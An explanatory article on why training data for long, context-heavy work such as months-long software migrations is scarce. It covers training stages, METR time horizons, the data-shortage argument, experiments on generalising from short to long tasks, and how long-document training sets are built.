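# Why Training Data for Long, Context-Heavy Work Is Hard to Build

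## What long, context-heavy work is and why its training data might run short

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding agents, learns much of what it can do by imitating records of human work. Its skills therefore depend partly on which kinds of work leave a record. Programming jobs, for example, can differ sharply in how much of a record they leave.

Fixing a one-line bug requires little context. For example, a program might crash whenever a customer's name contains an apostrophe, until someone corrects the faulty line. To learn this by imitation, a model needs to see the code, the error message and the correction, which take up perhaps a page of text. Programmers have published a huge number of such examples, because public code-hosting sites keep the history of each pull request, which is a proposed change to a shared code base, along with its description, review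 comments and final edits.

The other job is leading a three-month software migration, such as moving a company's billing system from an old database to a new one. Writing the new code is only a small part of what a model would have to learn. The leader has to find out which teams still rely on the old database, decide what to move first, notice in week three that two sets of totals disagree by a few cents, and drop a plan in week six because of something that came up in week two. To learn this by imitation, a model would need a record that covers all three months and includes what the leader knew at each decision. Part of that record exists in the company's tickets, chat and email, but people settled other matters on calls, and the leader never shared some of the reasoning.

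### How models learn from records

Text reaches a model as tokens, units that are usually a short word or part of a word. In next-token prediction the model reads the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every possible next one. The training program then adjusts the model so that the token that really came next would get a higher probability. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajLong*, write the quantity that training tries to lower as

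L = −(1 / Σ mₜ) × Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model gave it after reading everything before it. The logarithm of a probability is negative or zero, so the minus sign makes each token's penalty zero or positive. L is the average of these penalties. A token that the model rated at 0.5 has a penalty of about 0.7, while one it rated at 0.01 has a penalty of about 4.6, so the least expected tokens add the most to L. The factor mₜ is 1 for tokens that developers choose to count and 0 for the rest. In records of agents, which are models that act through tools such as a command line, developers often set mₜ to 0 for whatever the tools returned. The model still reads the result of a software test, but it learns to run tests rather than make up their results.

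The formula also shows why missing background harms training. The model can predict a step only from what comes earlier in the same record and fits in the context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. If the migration leader postponed a launch because of a phone call that nobody wrote down, the record contains the postponement without its cause, and a model trained on it learns, at best, that leaders sometimes postpone launches.

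Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, an NVIDIA paper by Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026), reports that developers usually pretrain on sequences of only 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to save computation. It also reports that pretraining collections contain almost no records of agents at work.

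Mid-training continues next-token prediction on a smaller, selected body of data, and it is the one of these two stages where long agent records are now added. NVIDIA's version uses sequences of 256,000 tokens, long enough for many whole code repositories. About a tenth of its data is trajectories, which are step-by-step records of what an agent saw, thought and did while attempting a task. Trajectories are added at this stage partly because of their length and partly because pretraining usually lacks the switch in the formula, so a model would learn to imitate the tools' output along with the agent's actions. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a technical report on a coding model, also describes a mid-training mixture that includes trajectories, with maximum lengths that grow from 32,000 to 512,000 tokens. *Youtu-LLM* (2025) describes a small model with a mid-training stage of 340 billion tokens for agent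 skills, and reports an overall gain of more than 6% on agent tasks.

These trajectories differ greatly from a record of the migration. Those in NVIDIA's mixture are synthetic, meaning that models did the recorded work. They number more than a million and total about 39 billion tokens, so they average fewer than 40,000 tokens each, roughly the length of a novella.

The next stage is fine-tuning, which is further training on a comparatively small set of examples of the wanted behaviour. Many of these examples are demonstrations, trajectories by a competent person or model that the model in training learns to imitate. Singhal and colleagues reserve their best trajectories for this stage. In reinforcement learning, the model instead attempts tasks in an environment, a software setting in which its actions have effects, such as a code repository with its tests, and the training program adjusts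 the model according to a score. This requires no demonstrations, but someone must still supply the task, the environment and a reliable score. A very long fine-tuning stage can reduce what a model later gains from reinforcement learning, which is one of NVIDIA's reasons for moving trajectories into mid-training.

### Long documents, long tasks and context

Work can be called "long" because the text is long, because the job is long or because the job needs a lot of background. Each of these can occur without the others, though discussions of long work often don't distinguish them.

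A year of a web server's logs may run to hundreds of millions of tokens, but finding the day with the most errors only requires counting. A person with a search tool can do it in minutes without knowing anything about the company. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, does not count that sort of work as long. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of searching for a few facts in ten million words, which many people could split up and do in parallel. For the same reason, METR regards a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

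A task is long, or long-horizon, when it has many steps that depend on one another, and its length is usually measured by how much time a skilled person would need. METR's typical example is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. Such a task may involve little reading and no inside knowledge. David Rein, a METR researcher, described one to the podcaster Daniel Filan in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. The person or AI has to repair a neural network whose embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside it, are in scrambled order. Machine-learning engineers need roughly eight hours to do decently, and they could have learned the necessary skills anywhere.

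High-context work depends on knowledge of a particular project, organisation or group of people, and it can be over in seconds. Suppose a colleague asks the migration leader whether it is safe to delete a column called "temp2" from the old database. She says no, because she remembers that the auditors' yearly report reads it. There was no long document and only one step, and the most gifted outsider could only have guessed. (The word "context" is unlucky here. A large context window gives a model room for such knowledge, but somebody still has to write the knowledge down and put it there.)

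How long a job takes also depends on how much context the worker already has. METR describes its two-hour tasks as what a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours, and expects that someone who already knew the project would often be quicker. The migration is hard to learn from records because it combines a mass of documents, months of steps that build on one another, and decisions that depend on what a few people happen to know.

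### What a time horizon measures

METR proposed a single scale for long tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). An AI's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully half the time, measured by how long skilled humans take. To time the tasks, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt them, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which reduces the effect of one slow finisher. If three people take one hour, one hour and eight hours, the task counts as two hours long, while an ordinary average would be three hours and twenty minutes. METR uses estimates when it lacks reliable timings.

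The AI then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results. In its usual form the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b log t)))

where t is the human time, a reflects how able the AI is, and b is how steeply its success falls as tasks lengthen. The curve passes through one half where a = b log t, so the 50% horizon is exp(a/b). For o3, an OpenAI model of 2025, this came to about 110 minutes, and METR found that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not give reliable readings above 16 hours, and the November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, still found fast progress.

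A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can complete, based on how long they take people, rather than how long the AI can run by itself. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so an agent might finish an eight-hour task in an hour or two. Another might run for days on a task that would take a person a few hours. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent has a 50% chance of completing every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR's figures show that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

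Equal multiples on the scale also represent unequal amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. In the refit, difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take them about 30. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

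For context-heavy work, the main limitation is the tasks themselves. METR designed them to be self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can check, so that they would be fair to both people and machines. In a January 2026 note for METR, one of the 2025 paper's main authors pointed out that most months-long human work requires collaboration, while none of the tasks involved interaction with a person. The tasks therefore cannot settle, the note's author concluded, whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project entirely alone or only with a manager's regular feedback. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November update added longer and more open-ended tasks, and models remained weaker where the work called for judgement. A rising horizon is good evidence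 about long, well-specified software tasks but much weaker evidence about the migration.

### The shortage argument

A 2025 critique of *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast in which AI overtakes the best human programmers by 2027, distinguished long-form data from workflow data. The worry about training data depends on this distinction. Long-form data is any long text, such as a novel, a finished report, or the complete code of the billing system after the migration. Workflow data records how a result came about, including the inputs, drafts, feedback and corrections as well as the result. The internet has a good deal of long-form data, but a count of long documents gives almost no idea of how much workflow data there is.

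*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, gives a similar example from finance. A developer may have plenty of finished financial models in Excel but no record of anyone building one. Forethought calls this a gap in coverage, meaning that the skill is absent from the data. More finished spreadsheets would increase the quantity of data and better ones would improve its quality, but neither would fill the gap.

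With that distinction in hand, the shortage argument runs as follows.

1. To become good at long tasks, a model needs examples of long work, because what it learns from short examples does not carry over far enough.
2. Existing text contains few such examples, above all few that include the workflow.
3. Making new ones is slow and costly, since somebody has to do the long work and record it.
4. The substitutes are inadequate, whether they are examples that models generate, short documents joined end to end, or trial and error.
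5. Progress on long tasks will therefore slow.

The critique's own guess at the delay ran from a few years to several decades.

The argument depends most on its first premise. If skill at short tasks extends to long ones, a shortage of long records would not hold AI back, however expensive they were. The premise also doesn't specify how many examples a model needs, which is the subject of much of the current disagreement. Forethought accepts that today's training methods need a great deal of data. It finds it plausible that a lack of data will delay the automation of AI research, where code is abundant but demonstrations of good research judgement are not. It expects the obstacle to shrink later, once AI systems doing that research find a learning method that needs no more examples than a person does. A few months of messy records might then be enough.

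Sceptics think the number will stay large. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects models to need "mind-stretching amounts" of expert trajectories in every field. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, makes a different objection in the same article, arguing that even a large jump in learning efficiency would not help where the data does not exist yet, because the knowledge is in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has run.

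The claim about substitutes could be true for some tasks and false for others. Trial and error might work well for an eight-hour programming task that a program can score, but badly for a migration whose mistakes surface at the next audit. The shortage would then slow AI progress on some long work and barely affect the rest. Even then, a time horizon measured on self-contained software tasks could keep rising.

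## Whether training on short tasks teaches long ones

The shortage argument's first premise is that skill at short tasks does not carry over far enough to long ones. This is hard to test on commercial models because outsiders do not know what data they were trained on. A model that seems to have generalized from short tasks to long ones may have been trained on the long ones too. Several research groups have therefore built small artificial settings in which they control every example.

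### A model that had seen only short tasks

Men, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*. They trained a randomly initialised model, which had not yet learned even English, on records from an invented crafting world much like those in video games. The player holds a stock of items, some of them useless, and must combine them to make a target item. For instance, Crystalgrain and Glowfern make a Quartz Solution, which can be an ingredient of something else. The task description never gives the recipes, so the model must have learned them in training.

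A task's length is the smallest number of crafting steps that reaches the target. Short tasks take one to five steps, middle tasks six to eight, and long tasks nine or more. The test tasks used new combinations of familiar items. Pass@8 is the share of tasks the model solved at least once in eight attempts. This is a generous measure, since a model with an independent 10% chance of success on each attempt would score 57%. A score near zero means that the model solved almost none of the tasks, even with eight attempts at each.

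| Training tasks | Pass@8, short | Pass@8, middle | Pass@8, long |
|---|---|---|---|
| All short | 93.12% | 0.83% | 0% |
| All short, 5% of middle | 93.75% | 51.88% | 1.25% |
| All short, 50% of middle | 93.75% | 54.58% | 1.46% |
| All short and middle, 5% of long | 91.25% | 47.29% | 11.46% |
| All short and middle, 50% of long | 98.54% | 90.00% | 78.54% |

The percentages in the first column are shares of the available tasks of that length, rather than shares of the whole training mixture.

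The drop from short to middle tasks in the first row is too large for accumulated small errors to explain. The model trained only on short tasks succeeded in about 90% of its attempts at them. If a typical short task takes three steps, the model got about 96.5% of steps right, and at that rate it should have completed a seven-step task about 78% of the time. It completed 0.4% of its attempts at middle tasks. After training on every short and middle task, the model succeeded in 88% of its attempts at middle tasks but still failed at almost all long ones, with a pass@8 of 2.71%.

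Men and colleagues conclude that a small amount of long data is enough to activate long planning. That fairly describes the results on the middle tasks, but 11% on the long ones shows little activation. The figures also rise and fall as more long tasks are added. Adding 5% of the long tasks cut the success rate per attempt on middle tasks from 88% to 42%, and adding half of them brought it back to 88%. Using all the long tasks gave a pass@8 on long tasks below 73%, which was lower than using half. No single percentage here is very reliable, but a gap between 0% and 79% is too wide to be noise.

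What the records contained mattered as well as how long they were. In another experiment, one model learned from records that listed only the actions. A second model learned from records that also wrote out the planning before each action: what the target is made of, which recipe produces each part, and which items in the stock fit. On short tasks the written planning raised pass@8 from 92.1% to 99.0%. On middle tasks the gain was 32.9 percentage points and on long tasks 42.9. The actions-only model learned faster at first and then levelled off lower. A complete log of what the migration leader did, without the changing picture of the project that she had in her head, might therefore teach much less than its length suggests. (Men and colleagues also found that faulty demonstrations ruined performance on longer tasks, and that later reinforcement learning could rescue a weak planner only within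 limits.)

A toy world like this can show that a network of the usual design does not automatically learn to make long plans from knowing the steps. It cannot show how much long data a large commercial model needs, and the 5% and 50% figures apply only to the toy world. A commercial model has already been trained on many examples of linked steps, such as proofs, repair manuals and programs in which one function calls another, while the model in the experiment was trained only on crafting records.

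The failure also occurs in a different toy problem. In *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, models that learned to find shortest routes on maps did well on maps they had never seen but consistently failed when the routes got longer.

### Longer puzzles with the same rules

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) got a more hopeful result in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*. They used pretrained models and built tasks that had the same rules and required the same kind of reasoning, differing only in the number of moves. Sudoku works well for this because the number of empty cells sets the number of moves. According to the research index labindex, most of the experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model with 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network).

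Length alone made reinforcement learning unstable. When a task takes more moves, the model finds a complete solution by chance less often, and the score for a failed attempt doesn't show which move was wrong. Kim and colleagues had most success when they reduced the number of decisions. The model could combine moves, for example by filling several cells in one turn, or it could work towards subgoals, such as completing one three-by-three box, and be scored on each subgoal. If a model makes the right choice 95% of the time, it gets through 45 choices without a mistake about 10% of the time. If it could fill three cells per turn with the same reliability, it would face 15 choices and get through them 46% of the time.

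Models that trained with fewer decisions also did better on puzzles longer than any they had trained on, which Kim and colleagues call horizon generalisation. WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that a model trained on puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells could solve puzzles with 45. The lay summary of *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports that agents trained on shorter tasks could often handle longer ones without further training, and that bundling and subgoals also improved results on web navigation and on Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle.

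Sudoku, however, is a favourable case for carrying skills over from short tasks to long ones. The board shows everything that matters, so the player has nothing to remember. After 15 correct moves, a puzzle with 45 empty cells becomes one with 30, and even the opening move is usually a local deduction of the kind shorter puzzles require. In the crafting world, the first sensible move towards a distant target depends on the whole tree of ingredients beneath it. Carry-over in Sudoku also had a limit unrelated to length. WisPaper reports that the models struggled when a puzzle needed a solving technique missing from their training.

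### Chaining short problems into long ones

If training on short tasks doesn't teach a model to do long ones, developers can link short tasks into longer ones. *H1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) links grade-school maths problems, which are plentiful, so that each answer feeds into the next question. In one chain, Weng earns $12 an hour and babysits for 50 minutes, so she makes $10. Betty wants a wallet that costs ten times that amount. She has half the money, her parents give her $15 and her grandparents give her $30, so she still needs $5. James writes a letter with that many pages to each of two friends twice a week, and the model has to work out how many pages he writes in a year, which is 1,040. Training rewards the model only if the last answer is right, so nobody has to check the steps in between.

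Before this training, the model, which had 3 billion parameters, solved 82.79% of single problems. If its mistakes were independent of one another, it should have solved 69% of two-problem chains and 57% of three-problem chains. It solved 35% and 20%. Motwani and colleagues express the gap with

sⱼ = p × σⱼ × sⱼ₋₁

where sⱼ is the chance that everything is still right after problem j, and p is the model's reliability on a single problem. The factor σⱼ covers whatever else the model needs at that point in a chain, such as keeping hold of earlier answers and putting them in the right place; for the first problem it is 1. The accuracy figures imply that σ₂ was about 0.51. Even when the model had solved the first problem and could have solved the second in isolation, it went wrong about half the time.

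Training on single problems did not fix this. It raised p from 0.83 to 0.87 but left σ₂ at about 0.49. With the same amount of computation, training on chains that grew in stages from one problem to five raised σ₂ to about 0.79. Accuracy rose from 35% to 59% on two-problem chains, from 3.6% to 9.8% on five-problem chains, and from zero to 3.5% on six-problem chains, which were longer than any in training. The order of training mattered. Starting with five-problem chains failed because the model so rarely reached a correct answer that it had almost nothing to learn from. Mixing all the lengths from the start made results on chains worse than no training at all.

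Training on chained problems also helped with some harder, unchained ones. On the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, accuracy rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, or from about one and a half to three of the 30 questions, compared with 6.9% after training on single problems. Propositional logic scores rose from 22.9% to 47.1%, while geometry scores fell slightly. Motwani and colleagues also found that a training set weighted moderately towards short chains could match an evenly balanced one if the model trained for longer.

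*Composition-RL* (2026) reports a similar benefit in models of several sizes. Training on chains of two problems raised accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69% for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 58% to 78% for a 30-billion-parameter model. *R-Horizon* (2025) joins existing problems into dependent sequences for both training and testing, and presents these sequences as an inexpensive substitute for the long problems that training sets lack.

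These results support the shortage argument's first premise, because practicing the parts of a task did very little to teach the whole task, as in the crafting world. But they weaken its conclusion, because a program could easily make any number of the missing long examples without a person doing the long work.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found the same imbalance in models that edited data structures such as lists. A single-skill task might ask for one insertion into [1, 2, 3], while a combined task might ask the model to insert 4 at position 2, delete position 0, insert 5 at position 1 and give the final list, [2, 5, 4, 3]. Training on combined tasks generally improved performance on both kinds, but training on single edits did not reliably improve performance on combined tasks. Models fine-tuned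 on worked solutions did well at the lengths they had seen but deteriorated sharply on larger cases, where models trained with reinforcement learning did better. *OMEGA* (2025) reports a similar result in mathematics, where models that had mastered two skills separately failed in almost all cases on problems that needed both.

### What a pretrained model already knows

Whether training on short tasks carries over to long ones seems to depend partly on how well the model can link steps before that training begins. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter model on four-step tasks. Each task chains together simple operations on tables, such as sorting or filtering rows. At each step the model picks one of two operations, and software does the rest. After training, the model completed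 all 20 new four-step tasks, 5 of 20 eight-step tasks and none of the 16-step tasks.

This resembles the crafting world result, but Nie and colleagues could see more of what went wrong. They placed the model at the right point in a 16-step task, with every earlier step done correctly, and asked only for the next choice. From the fifth step on, it chose correctly 50.4% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would. Earlier mistakes could not be the cause, and the later steps were no harder than the early ones, but by then the screen was full of tables left over from previous steps. When Nie and colleagues hid the contents of every table except those the next step needed, the same model completed all 20 eight-step tasks and 18 of the 16-step ones. Not all of the gain came from the tidier screen, because wrong choices often involved a hidden table, so hiding tables also gave away part of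 the answer.

A 27-billion-parameter model with no training on these tasks completed 19 of the eight-step tasks and 16 of the 16-step ones with everything visible. The two models differ in more than size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Still, the larger model had evidently learned elsewhere most of the skill the smaller one lacked. A shortage of long examples that severely limits a small model may hurt a large one much less, at least on tasks as orderly as these.

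Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, looked at what happens when the longer problems come with a score but no worked solutions. They taught a small pretrained model to do arithmetic with scrambled symbols in two to five steps, then used reinforcement learning on problems of six to nine steps. Some problems asked for a result and others for an unknown starting value. A model that had seen both forward and backward solutions learned to match the method to the problem and got at least 95% of the longer problems right. A model that had seen only forward solutions stalled at about 60% because it made essentially no progress on the problems suited to working backwards. Training on longer problems improved methods the model already had but did not produce new ones.

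A task's structure can matter as much as its length. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The skills that models learned through reinforcement learning carried over to games with more numbers and to calculations arranged in ways they had not seen in training. The models learned calculations that split evenly into two halves before deep, lopsided ones, and remained unreliable when most of the calculation was in the right-hand part of the expression.

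### What a long task needs beyond its parts

*Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* gives a condition under which practice on nearby goals should be enough for distant ones. The best next action towards the distant goal must also be the best one towards a waypoint. For example, a driver heading for a city 500 miles away makes the same first turn as a driver heading for a motorway junction on the route, so anyone who can reach each junction in turn can reach the city. Sudoku comes close to meeting this condition, since filling in a cell that the rules force is correct however many cells remain.

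The condition assumes that a suitable waypoint exists and that the agent acts as if heading there. In the billing migration, finding the waypoints is much of the work. The migration leader might leave the customer table alone for a month because three teams still write to it, but an engineer whose only goal was to copy it by Friday would copy it. A model trained on week-long copying jobs would learn to copy tables well but would never see a reason to wait.

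Long tasks can also require combining results produced at different times, a difficulty that doesn't arise in the individual steps. In their hardest tasks, He and colleagues had models build a tree in which separate branches of calculation eventually merge, so the model must retrieve results from much earlier instead of carrying forward the latest one. The models were nearly perfect at the individual operations, but for those that had practised only these operations, accuracy on complete trees fell to almost zero as the trees grew. Practice on complete trees helped a great deal, but accuracy still dropped steeply with size. He and colleagues judge this kind of dependence a greater obstacle than length or switching between skills. The migration has many such dependencies. For example, the few cents' difference in week three may make sense only alongside a rounding rule that somebody mentioned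 in week one.

The chained maths problems leave most of this out. Whoever builds the chain writes the links into the question, so the model never has to discover that Betty's wallet depends on Weng's wages. The chains also fit in a single prompt. *KLong* points out that extremely long tasks overflow the context window, so an agent has to manage what it keeps in context, a skill that short problems don't require. A person could finish a five-problem chain in minutes, so success on one is weak evidence about work that takes weeks.

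Knowing when to keep working may be another such skill. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares agents that learned to use a command line from shorter or longer stretches of a stronger model's trajectories. Agents trained on short stretches gave up too early. Longer stretches made them substantially more reliable, and around 12,000 tokens gave the best balance of reliability and efficiency. Beyond that length, agents tended to keep working longer than necessary. The longer examples therefore taught something the shorter ones did not, though the useful length was still far below that of a months-long project.

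If habits like persistence are common to many kinds of work, long examples from one field could help in another. Surge AI, a company that sells training data, trained a large open model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, on long office tasks that involved documents, spreadsheets and web research but no coding. It reports that the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, rose by 5.8 percentage points. Surge compared attempts from before and after training and found that the trained model ran tests earlier and more often, and made smaller, more targeted changes. In one office task, the untrained model identified a first-year course that broke the rules for a student's timetable but later chose it while repairing an overloaded semester, whereas the trained model followed the rule.

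This is a vendor's result about its own product. The training tasks were already long, so it concerns transfer between kinds of work rather than from short tasks to long ones. A before-and-after comparison also cannot separate the effect of the tasks' length from the effect of more practice with tools. But if the result holds up, developers who lack records of long coding projects could partly substitute long records of other work.

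## What public text records of long projects

Published text is the easiest place to look for long examples, and it contains many complete short tasks. Suppose someone on a programming forum asks about a bug like the apostrophe crash and a stranger posts the corrected line. The two people share no background, so the stranger can use only what the question contains, and the page gives a model trained on it almost all the information the stranger had.

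Colleagues on a long project already know most of what they would have to explain to a stranger, so they write little of it down, and much of what they do write stays private. They publish for outsiders who want the result, so the web contains the finished program, report or paper but little about the months of work behind it.

### A research paper and the year behind it

*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) traces eight research projects step by step, using the researchers' own accounts. In one project, the researchers wanted a program that could turn a table of facts into prose after training on only a few hundred examples. After a first experiment, they concluded that copying words from the table was easy to learn from so few examples, but writing fluent language was not. They searched for earlier work on learning language from few examples, then reread a paper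 they had started from, which described a network that switches between generating words and copying them. This time they saw that they could replace the generating half with a pretrained language model and keep the rest. They tested the new design with 50, 100, 200 and 500 training examples.

A published paper seldom follows that path. As Li and Chen point out, it reports the final idea and the experiments that support it, and leaves out the intermediate reasoning, the implementation decisions and the failed attempts. If a project like this took a year, the public record would typically look like this:

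| What went into the year | What outsiders can usually find |
|---|---|
| The question and the earlier work | The introduction and the references, arranged to suit the finished argument |
| The first idea and its results | Little or nothing |
| Literature searches | The papers cited, without the searches or the papers that turned out not to help |
| Failed experiments and bugs | Perhaps an appendix, or traces in old versions of the code |
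| Conversations with colleagues | Names in the acknowledgements |
| Drafts | The final version, sometimes an earlier one |
| Reviewers' objections and the replies | Complete at some conferences, absent elsewhere |
| Reasons for each change of plan | Those that also help to justify the final design |
| The final method and results | Nearly everything, often with the code |

The published record of a long project is also short. *DataSculpt* (2024), which describes a way of assembling long training texts, reports that academic papers are typically between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens long, so the paper from a year's work can be shorter than a novella.

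Asking the researchers afterwards recovers only part of what is missing. Dated code and experiment logs can confirm the order of events, but no comparable record can confirm the researchers' reasons, and people have limited access to their own past reasoning. Li and Chen therefore recommend recording projects while they are under way. They also found that finished text is a poor guide to which ideas people have tried. In ten of 26 blind comparisons, a judge that saw only the final wording rated an untested rewrite of an idea above the version the researchers had carried out.

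### How much of the web is long

Most web pages are far shorter than a research paper. Freeburg's survey of 13 public training collections, *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026), gives a median document length of 244 tokens (a paragraph or two) for a web collection and 77,297 tokens for a collection of books.

Medians show little about the few very long documents, so Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026) also counted the tokens in such documents in *RefinedGAW*, their collection from German university websites. The shares below are calculated from these counts. The cut-off of 131,072 tokens is roughly the length of a full-sized novel.

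| Collection | Main contents | Share of tokens in documents above the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb2, German part | General web pages | 0.13% |
| RefinedGAW, German web pages | University web pages | 3.7% |
| RefinedGAW, complete | University web pages and PDFs in all languages | 25% |
| German Commons | Mixed sources, including books and legal texts | 36% |

Much of the web's long text is in PDFs, which open training collections largely ignored until recently. PDFs make up only about 0.6% of the files in Common Crawl, the public web archive behind most of those collections, but Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025) extracted more than three trillion tokens from them. Its median document has about 5,300 characters, twice the median in comparable collections. The longest 5% of its documents each have more than about 68,000 characters, compared with 11,000 to 13,000 for the longest 5% in the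 other collections.

Long text used to be scarcer partly because Common Crawl stored only the first megabyte of each file, which is plenty for a web page but too little for many PDFs. In *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text*, Foppiano (2026) examined 7.9 million PDFs from a 2021 crawl for which complete copies also existed. The limit had cut short 23% of them, but these were the long ones and held 63% of the text. Because a PDF with its end missing is often unreadable, standard software failed to recover 55% to 62% of all the text in the collection. Common Crawl raised the limit to five megabytes in 2025, but the new limit would still have cut short PDFs holding 30% of the collection's text.

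Developers can fix this by downloading the files again, as Hugging Face did for well over 100 million of them. But the recovered PDFs are usually finished products too, such as reports, manuals and government papers. Others are just records, and a site with hundreds of thousands of horse-racing records ranks high among the sources of the English documents. Idahl and colleagues warn that a long document is not necessarily coherent or useful for training.

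### How developers build long-document training sets

Ordinary web text contains little long material, so developers collect long documents separately and add them late in training. *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2024), an influential early recipe, reports how many tokens in SlimPajama, a large open collection, come from documents of at least 64,000 tokens. Books supplied 33.2 billion, general web pages 15.3 billion, scientific papers from one large archive 5.2 billion, Wikipedia about 0.1 billion, and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange even less.

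Single code files are rarely that long, so Gao and colleagues joined all the files in each code repository into one document, producing 98.8 billion tokens of long text, three times as much as the books. The files in a repository refer to one another, unlike a random collection of pages. In tests on long inputs, models trained on an equal mixture of books and repositories averaged 54.6 points, compared with 50.9 for models trained on long web pages. Training only on long documents worsened results on long inputs, and the best mixture was 60% long and 40% short documents.

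Books have become rarer in open training collections. By Freeburg's count, they made up about 15% of The Pile, a widely used collection from 2020, but only 0.2% of Dolma, a collection from 2024. Dolma's successor has no book source. The Allen Institute for AI trained its open model Olmo 3 on that successor and relied on scientific PDFs for long documents instead.

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes in detail the recipe for extending the model's context window from 8,192 tokens to 65,536. The pool of long documents contains 639 billion tokens in 22.3 million documents, with about 240 billion tokens in PDFs longer than 64,000 tokens. About 12,000 PDFs are longer than a million tokens each. The developers filtered the pool with gzip, a file-compression program, removing the fifth of the text that shrank most and the fifth that shrank least. Text that shrinks a lot is usually repetitive, and text that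 hardly shrinks is often garbled.

The smaller version of the model then trained on 50 billion tokens, 34% from the long pool and 66% from short, high-quality text. Scores on short tasks fell by 0.8 points with this mixture and by 2.5 points with the proportions reversed. The final mixture included no PDFs longer than 64,000 tokens, and the pool's longest documents did not fit in the context window.

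About half of the long portion also contained artificial exercises, because most long documents don't require readers to find and combine scattered information. An older model wrote the exercises and inserted them into the PDFs. Some involved counting how often certain words occurred in a section. Others combined passages about one topic into a quiz, a debate or a film scene. The exercises improved results on RULER, a set of artificial tests such as finding a planted fact in a long text.

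Such recipes don't transfer reliably between models. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on a newer coding model, reports that adding Olmo 3's long mixture while holding everything else constant lowered RULER scores by two to three percentage points at every length tested. Other mixtures gave very similar results, and training on more than about 30 billion tokens of long text brought essentially no further gain. Mellum2's own mixture took some of its long examples from agent trajectories prepared for fine-tuning.

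### Length without distant connections

A developer short of long documents could simply join short ones together. But the added length helps only if the earlier text makes the later text easier to predict. If a soup recipe follows an article on tax law, then

p(next word | tax article, recipe so far) ≈ p(next word | recipe so far)

and the model gains nothing by looking back at the tax article. A 65,536-token sequence could hold about 155 pages of 422 tokens, the median length in FineWeb2's German part, yet no word in it would have more than a page of useful text behind it.

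Developers still join documents to fill their training sequences, since empty space wastes computation. *Olmo 3* describes a recipe that also prevents the model from looking back past the start of the current document, because unrelated text can teach it connections that don't exist. A long sequence of short documents then gives the model only short contexts to learn from.

To find documents with real long-range connections, researchers can compare a model's predictions with and without the distant text. One such method, LongPPL, marks a token as a "key" token when

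log p(token | long context) − log p(token | short context) > α

and log p(token | long context) > β

The first condition requires the distant text to make the token much easier to predict. The second excludes tokens that remain hard to predict even with that text. Suppose a manual names a replacement part in chapter one and repeats the name in chapter nine. A model given only the last few pages can't predict the name, but a model given the whole manual can, so the name is a key token. The more key tokens a document has for its length, the more its later parts depend on its earlier ones.

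In *Which Long Documents Matter?*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used this measure in a controlled test. They gave copies of a three-billion-parameter model the same amount of further training, in sequences of 128,000 tokens, but chose the text for each copy differently. One copy learned from documents that a program had repacked to fill the sequences, and another from randomly chosen documents that were naturally that long. The two hardly differed on short inputs. At 128,000 tokens, the copy trained on naturally long documents scored about 3.3 points higher on RULER and 2.5 points higher on HELMET, a broader set of tests that includes answering questions about long documents.

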